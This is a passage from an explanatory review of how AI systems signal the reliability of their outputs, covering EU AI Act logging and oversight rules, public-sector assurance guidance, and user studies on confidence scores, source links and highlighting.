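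If the efficiency claim had linked to the measured computation, a reader could have seen the contradiction in a minute. The link would not have explained why the system made the claim, but the reader could have rejected the claim without knowing that.

Rasheed and colleagues also argue that larger models will not make such records unnecessary, because users need to know which sources support a conclusion even when it is correct. This is convincing for someone who has to defend a memo to a committee, but less so for someone who only needs the answer to be right. They respond to the objection that evidence graphs cost too much or slow the system down by citing agents that became cheaper to run when they stored their work as a graph. But those results concern completing tasks, not auditing them, so the cost of keeping a full evidence graph for every report is still unclear.

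### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The requirements would probably apply to a system that scored loan applicants, but not to the analyst's assistant, which reads fund documents.

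These requirements do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows the official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

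In the European Commission's published version of the Act, Article 12 covers logs, Article 13 covers information for the organization using the system, Article 14 covers human oversight and Article 15 covers accuracy.

| Article | Main requirement for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 | Instructions for use give its accuracy, the metrics used, known limits and, where applicable, help with interpreting outputs and logs |
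| 14 | People can detect anomalies, interpret outputs, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on them, override them and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy is appropriate and consistent over the system's lifetime, and the instructions state it |

None of the four articles explicitly requires a confidence score, an out-of-distribution alert or a source record with each output. The accuracy figure in the instructions describes the system as a whole, much as a model card does. A provider might still add these signals, because Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret an output, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies.

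The logs are the closest thing to a record of individual outputs, but Article 12 of the law sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. With access to that database, an auditor could look up the match. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

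*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with the law when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carries out, and the paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction. In the analyst's case, an ordinary log could show that the assistant retrieved the supplement and that she approved the memo, but not whether she opened the supplement. The proposed record would clearly help an auditor. It is less certain that the law requires one, because Article 12 describes the purposes of a log and leaves most of its contents open.

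### Assurance documents and a test of their gaps

Public bodies also follow guidance on AI assurance, the testing, documentation and review that justify relying on a system. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compares 19 UK and 18 EU documents containing such guidance. Under both sets, organizations should test outputs and have people oversee them, but can choose many of the measures and pass marks themselves. The UK guidance mostly has public bodies check their own use of AI, while the EU places more of the testing on providers. A public body that builds a tool on a purchased model may itself count as a provider under the AI Act.

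The documents vary in how much they cover individual outputs. A guide from six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but sets no limit on how often the answers may differ. A UK testing framework gives, as an example, a test that is passed if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The UK's template for public transparency records lets an organisation leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, which would make it hard for an outsider to repeat a test.

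Yorke also ran an experiment to show what an average accuracy figure can hide. Yorke had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, then compared the labels with those of human coders. The configurations differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning.

Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different configurations. Even when Yorke ran the same configuration five times, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. The main comparison may also include changes in the model over time, because Yorke ran those repeats five months later and the provider could have updated the model.

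All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, but that label differed from the human one for 191 of them, so agreement between configurations did not prove correctness. Keeping only the 908 questions raised the default configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An organization that reported only the higher figure would need to disclose which questions it had left out.

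Results varied even more for a rule that flagged outputs for human review when their score, taken from token probabilities, was below 0.99. Under the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, which by the published figures contained about 240 of the 365 labels that differed from the human ones. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, or about 11, so reviewers could have caught at most that many of some 378 differences. This may be partly because the software sometimes read the score from a token that came before the final label. Both configurations would satisfy a policy that requires only that people review uncertain outputs.

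Checking sources would not resolve all of these differences. In one question, an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five configurations filed it under law and crime, while the other three filed it under social welfare. An auditor who read the question could reasonably accept either label. Such choices affect the totals. International affairs overtook government operations as the largest topic under three of the eight configurations, and an auditor could not confirm or refute that result from any single question.

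Yorke therefore proposes a short assurance record for each use of a system. It would include the intended use, the model version and configuration, the test cases and any exclusions, and how much individual labels and overall conclusions changed between runs. It would also include the review rule, the person responsible, and a list of what nobody had tested. The assurance record would complement a source record by documenting the process that produced many outputs.

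The proposal is untested, and the experiment covers one model and one task, with human labels that may sometimes be wrong. The experiment also shows why an organization should keep the raw outputs. Yorke originally ran 17 configurations, but the deletion of a cloud environment destroyed the model's full responses. The labels and scores survived for only eight configurations, and nobody can now check how the software extracted those scores from the responses.

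## How people read the signals and what they do with them

A source record that takes two minutes to check protects the bank only if the analyst checks it. People can report distrusting an answer and still use it, so studies of such records need careful reading. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it reviews measure reliance, but few measure skepticism or verification directly.

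An assistant can display its reliability signals in several forms:

| Display | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "90%" below the answer |
| Label | "High confidence" |
| Hedged wording | "I could not confirm the 90-day period" |
| Highlighting | The 90-day sentence on a red background |
| Source link | A link to page 41 of the prospectus |
| Claim-by-claim panel | Each claim beside its supporting passage, with unsupported claims marked |

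### What readers think "confidence" means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during their interview.

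How the analyst reads a score of 0.90 affects what she does next. If she reads it as a probability, she expects one such answer in ten to be wrong. But if she thinks it means someone has already checked the answer, she has no reason to open the prospectus. She could make this mistake even when the score is well calibrated.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that a number with no stated basis was vague. Many also wanted sources and treated a confidence score as a cue to look at the evidence.

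Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 fell in between. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common checks, while asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Yet 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 72% said the same about financial planning. Because respondents described their own habits, they may have overstated how much they check.

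### An experiment with 5,151 people

In the third study, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. In half of the versions, the chatbot's answer was wrong. For example, the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

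The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five: a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or hedged wording. High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

The table gives the main differences. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The second value can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

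| Comparison | Rating | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers, before the reveal | Accuracy | 0.16 |
| High and low confidence, before the reveal | Accuracy | about 0.16 |
| Label and percentage, before the reveal | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons and percentage, before the reveal | Trust | 0.16 |
| Right and wrong answers, after the reveal | Trust | 1.94 |

Before the reveal, people rated the accuracy of wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 on average and that of right answers 3.78. An arbitrary high or low confidence signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, got the lowest trust ratings. Many ratings did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

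The type of indicator accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in initial trust and had no detectable effect after the reveal. The missing effect after the reveal matters less, because a confidence label adds nothing once someone knows that an answer is wrong. The weak effect before the reveal is more worrying, because that is when a supervisor has to decide.

After people learned whether an answer was right, their trust fell by 1.42 points on average for wrong answers and rose by 0.45 for right ones. Trust also fell further after a high-confidence signal than after a low-confidence one, so Warren and colleagues suggest that developers prefer cautious signals. The difference was small (d = 0.11) and may be partly because people who saw high confidence started with more trust.

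Participants gave medical answers lower ratings for accuracy and trust than answers on the other two topics. Warren and colleagues also describe confidence signals as less effective for medical questions, but the evidence for this is weak because the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

The experiment measured only what people thought. Participants couldn't click on sources and didn't have to act on the answer, so the experiment can't show whether a low score would have made anyone check the dose.

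### Whether people open the sources

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, source links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people have to open a link to see whether it supports a claim. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how often 12 undergraduates opened reference links on nine chatbots. The students had to judge whether each answer was accurate, and nobody mentioned the references to them.

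Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering, which can open a preview, and about 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample is very small and the chatbots date from mid-2025, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Mouse movements also don't show whether someone read a visible web address and judged the source by its name.

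In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages a larger group of 199 people visited. Each participant answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could search the web using a button below the chatbot or consult any other source.

Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a page other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it (p = .92).

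Hardly any of them used the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. A fresh search could help the analyst find a supplement that the assistant had missed, which is an advantage over following a link. But it takes longer and doesn't show whether the cited page supports the claim.

Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict more accurate answers, but consulting other AI tools did. This is weak evidence against web searches in general, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A bank's documents would usually be a better place to check.

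Tone also affected reliance. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for a friendly version with emojis as for a neutral version with the same content. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right but narrowly missed statistical significance, so friendliness may increase agreement with any answer.

### A score for this case or a record on similar ones

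The small study by Cohen and colleagues left it unclear whether showing a probability improves decisions. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of performance information on 272 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, using details such as age, education and working hours. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Everyone first did ten practice cases and learned after every case whether they had been right.

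One group saw how often the model had been right about similar people, for example 82.5% of the time. People counted as similar if a decision tree put them in the same subgroup. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's details, and the researchers trained it to predict where the model would make mistakes. Mbacke and colleagues use the same idea when they count correct answers to the 20 most similar questions.

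Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that both the confidence score and the record were misleadingly high for half of the model's errors and suitably low for the other half. The last two columns of the table show the odds of following wrong advice, relative to people who saw only the model's answer.

| Shown to participants | Average score | Odds when the signal was misleading | Odds when the signal was suitably low |
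|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The overall accuracy figure hardly helped, probably because it was the same for every case. The other two signals varied from case to case, and people followed wrong advice less often when the signal was low and more often when it was misleadingly high. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about how well they understood the model.

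A later article, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), applies these results to doctors, although the experiment did not recruit any. Its abstract says the record on similar cases improved decisions, but does not mention that confidence scores did at least as well. It also says the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original data, people who saw the record were more likely to follow confident but wrong advice than people who saw only the answer. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

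The evidence that either signal improves decisions is also modest. The significant gains are relative to the group without AI, which Behzad and colleagues recruited in a separate batch instead of by random assignment. Compared with the answer alone, the record on similar cases added 2.5 percentage points and the confidence score added 3.5. With about 55 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 3.4 points, so the first gain is within the margin and the second is at its edge.

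### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting seems to solve a problem with whole-answer scores by showing the analyst which sentence to doubt. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting with two other displays in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw GPT-4o's advice, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus.

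One group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. Another saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify it. A third saw the reasoning without a stated answer and had to work out what it implied. A control group saw ordinary advice.

The three displays could reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they also tended to reduce reliance on right advice. Highlighting had the smallest effect of the three on what people did, and it worsened their opinion of the advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Leaving out the answer made people rely more on themselves but also take significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

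Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that highlighting can increase agreement. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answers, and the other groups also saw uncertainty for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

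| Uncertainty shown for | Effect on what people felt | Effect on what they did |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers | No increase in agreement with the AI |
| Each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers | Less outside checking, with no increase in agreement |
| Each word | No comparable fall reported | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The step display was a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty. People who saw it may have felt that they were checking the answer by studying the diagram, although all the information in it came from the same model.

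The word display colored each word by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, with darker red for lower values. A wrong word to which the model gave a high probability would therefore be almost unmarked. Readers may take a lack of red as a sign that the word is correct, which could explain the increase in agreement.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of detail. The model generated the whole-answer and step scores as text, while the word scores came from token probabilities, and each display looked different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. But the result can't show whether highlighting based on a better signal, such as a check against the cited passage, would also have increased agreement.

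### A claim-by-claim panel for researchers

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display based on such a check with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, most with more than five years of experience. Each had to improve two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against likely criticism. A chatbot answered questions about the papers.

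For one draft, participants could click a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source text. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits the answers and the papers into claims and matches them. A side panel showed claims from the papers in teal if the answer included them and in red if they were relevant but left out. An ordinary source link doesn't show such omissions. PaperTrail also flagged evidence in the answer that had no close match in the papers.

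Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how little of the draft each person changed:

reliance = 1 − L / max(n₁, n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words in the draft and the final text, not counting common words such as "the", and L is the smallest number of word additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. A score of 1 means no changes.

| Measure | Source text | PaperTrail | p-value |
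|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Confidence in their own work (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |

The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. With the source text, those who trusted the model more also changed less of the draft (r = 0.57), but with PaperTrail, trust and the amount of editing were almost unrelated (r = 0.06).

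Time was one reason. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half complained about the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the panel cluttered on a laptop screen.

The study's design may also have hidden some benefit. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, not the draft being edited, so participants had to ask about a claim in the draft before the panel could help. The reliance measure also counts edits regardless of their quality. A researcher who carefully checked the draft and found it correct would get the same score of 1 as one who never read it, and correcting a single wrong number would barely lower the score. The study therefore shows that lower trust did not lead to more editing, but it does not show that the researchers missed the same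 errors.

### From lay readers to professional supervisors

Most of these participants judged unfamiliar subjects for small payments and were not accountable for mistakes. The analyst knows what a concentration limit is, which should help her notice an implausible figure. She also uses the same assistant every week, and having to defend her memo to a committee gives her a reason to open the source.

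She could also face legal consequences. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts in several jurisdictions have also penalized lawyers for filing documents with invented citations, which the courts treated as a failure to verify. A disclaimer may therefore give an organization little protection. These cases also show that some professionals skip checks despite a clear duty, but not how many.

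The studies give little reason to assume that people with relevant training respond much better. The NASA researchers were experienced professionals, but they had volunteered without pay and nothing depended on the quality of their drafts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also left out 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through the tasks without using the tools, and a workplace would include such people. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how the students used its diagnostic advice. Buijsman gives a similar example of recruiters who did worse with the more accurate system.

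More specific information may work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail improved error detection and reliance in three kinds of task. The bank's equivalent might be a note that the assistant often misses recent supplements. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people engaged more with sources when they could expand the evidence beside a claim instead of following a link to another page. Participants were judging whether claims were true, which is close to the analyst's task.

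Habits could also differ at work because employers can require checking. Yazan and colleagues let participants decide whether to check, and participants' general trust in chatbots strongly influenced the decision. A bank can require its analysts to open every cited passage, which would leave less room for personal habit. But analysts could open a passage without reading it, and an analyst with 40 claims to check would face at least as much time pressure as the NASA researchers described.

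Errors are also much rarer at work than in most of these experiments, where half of the answers were often wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that highlighting makes the analyst recheck an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones, and that each recheck costs $10 and finds any error. The cost of each additional error she finds depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong:

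| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Extra rechecks | Extra errors found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 100 | $12.50 |
| 100 | 65 | 20 | $32.50 |
| 20 | 53 | 4 | $132.50 |

If she rejected highlighted answers without looking them up, as participants in an experiment can, the bank would also lose correct answers. In the last row, it would lose 49 correct answers and avoid only four errors.
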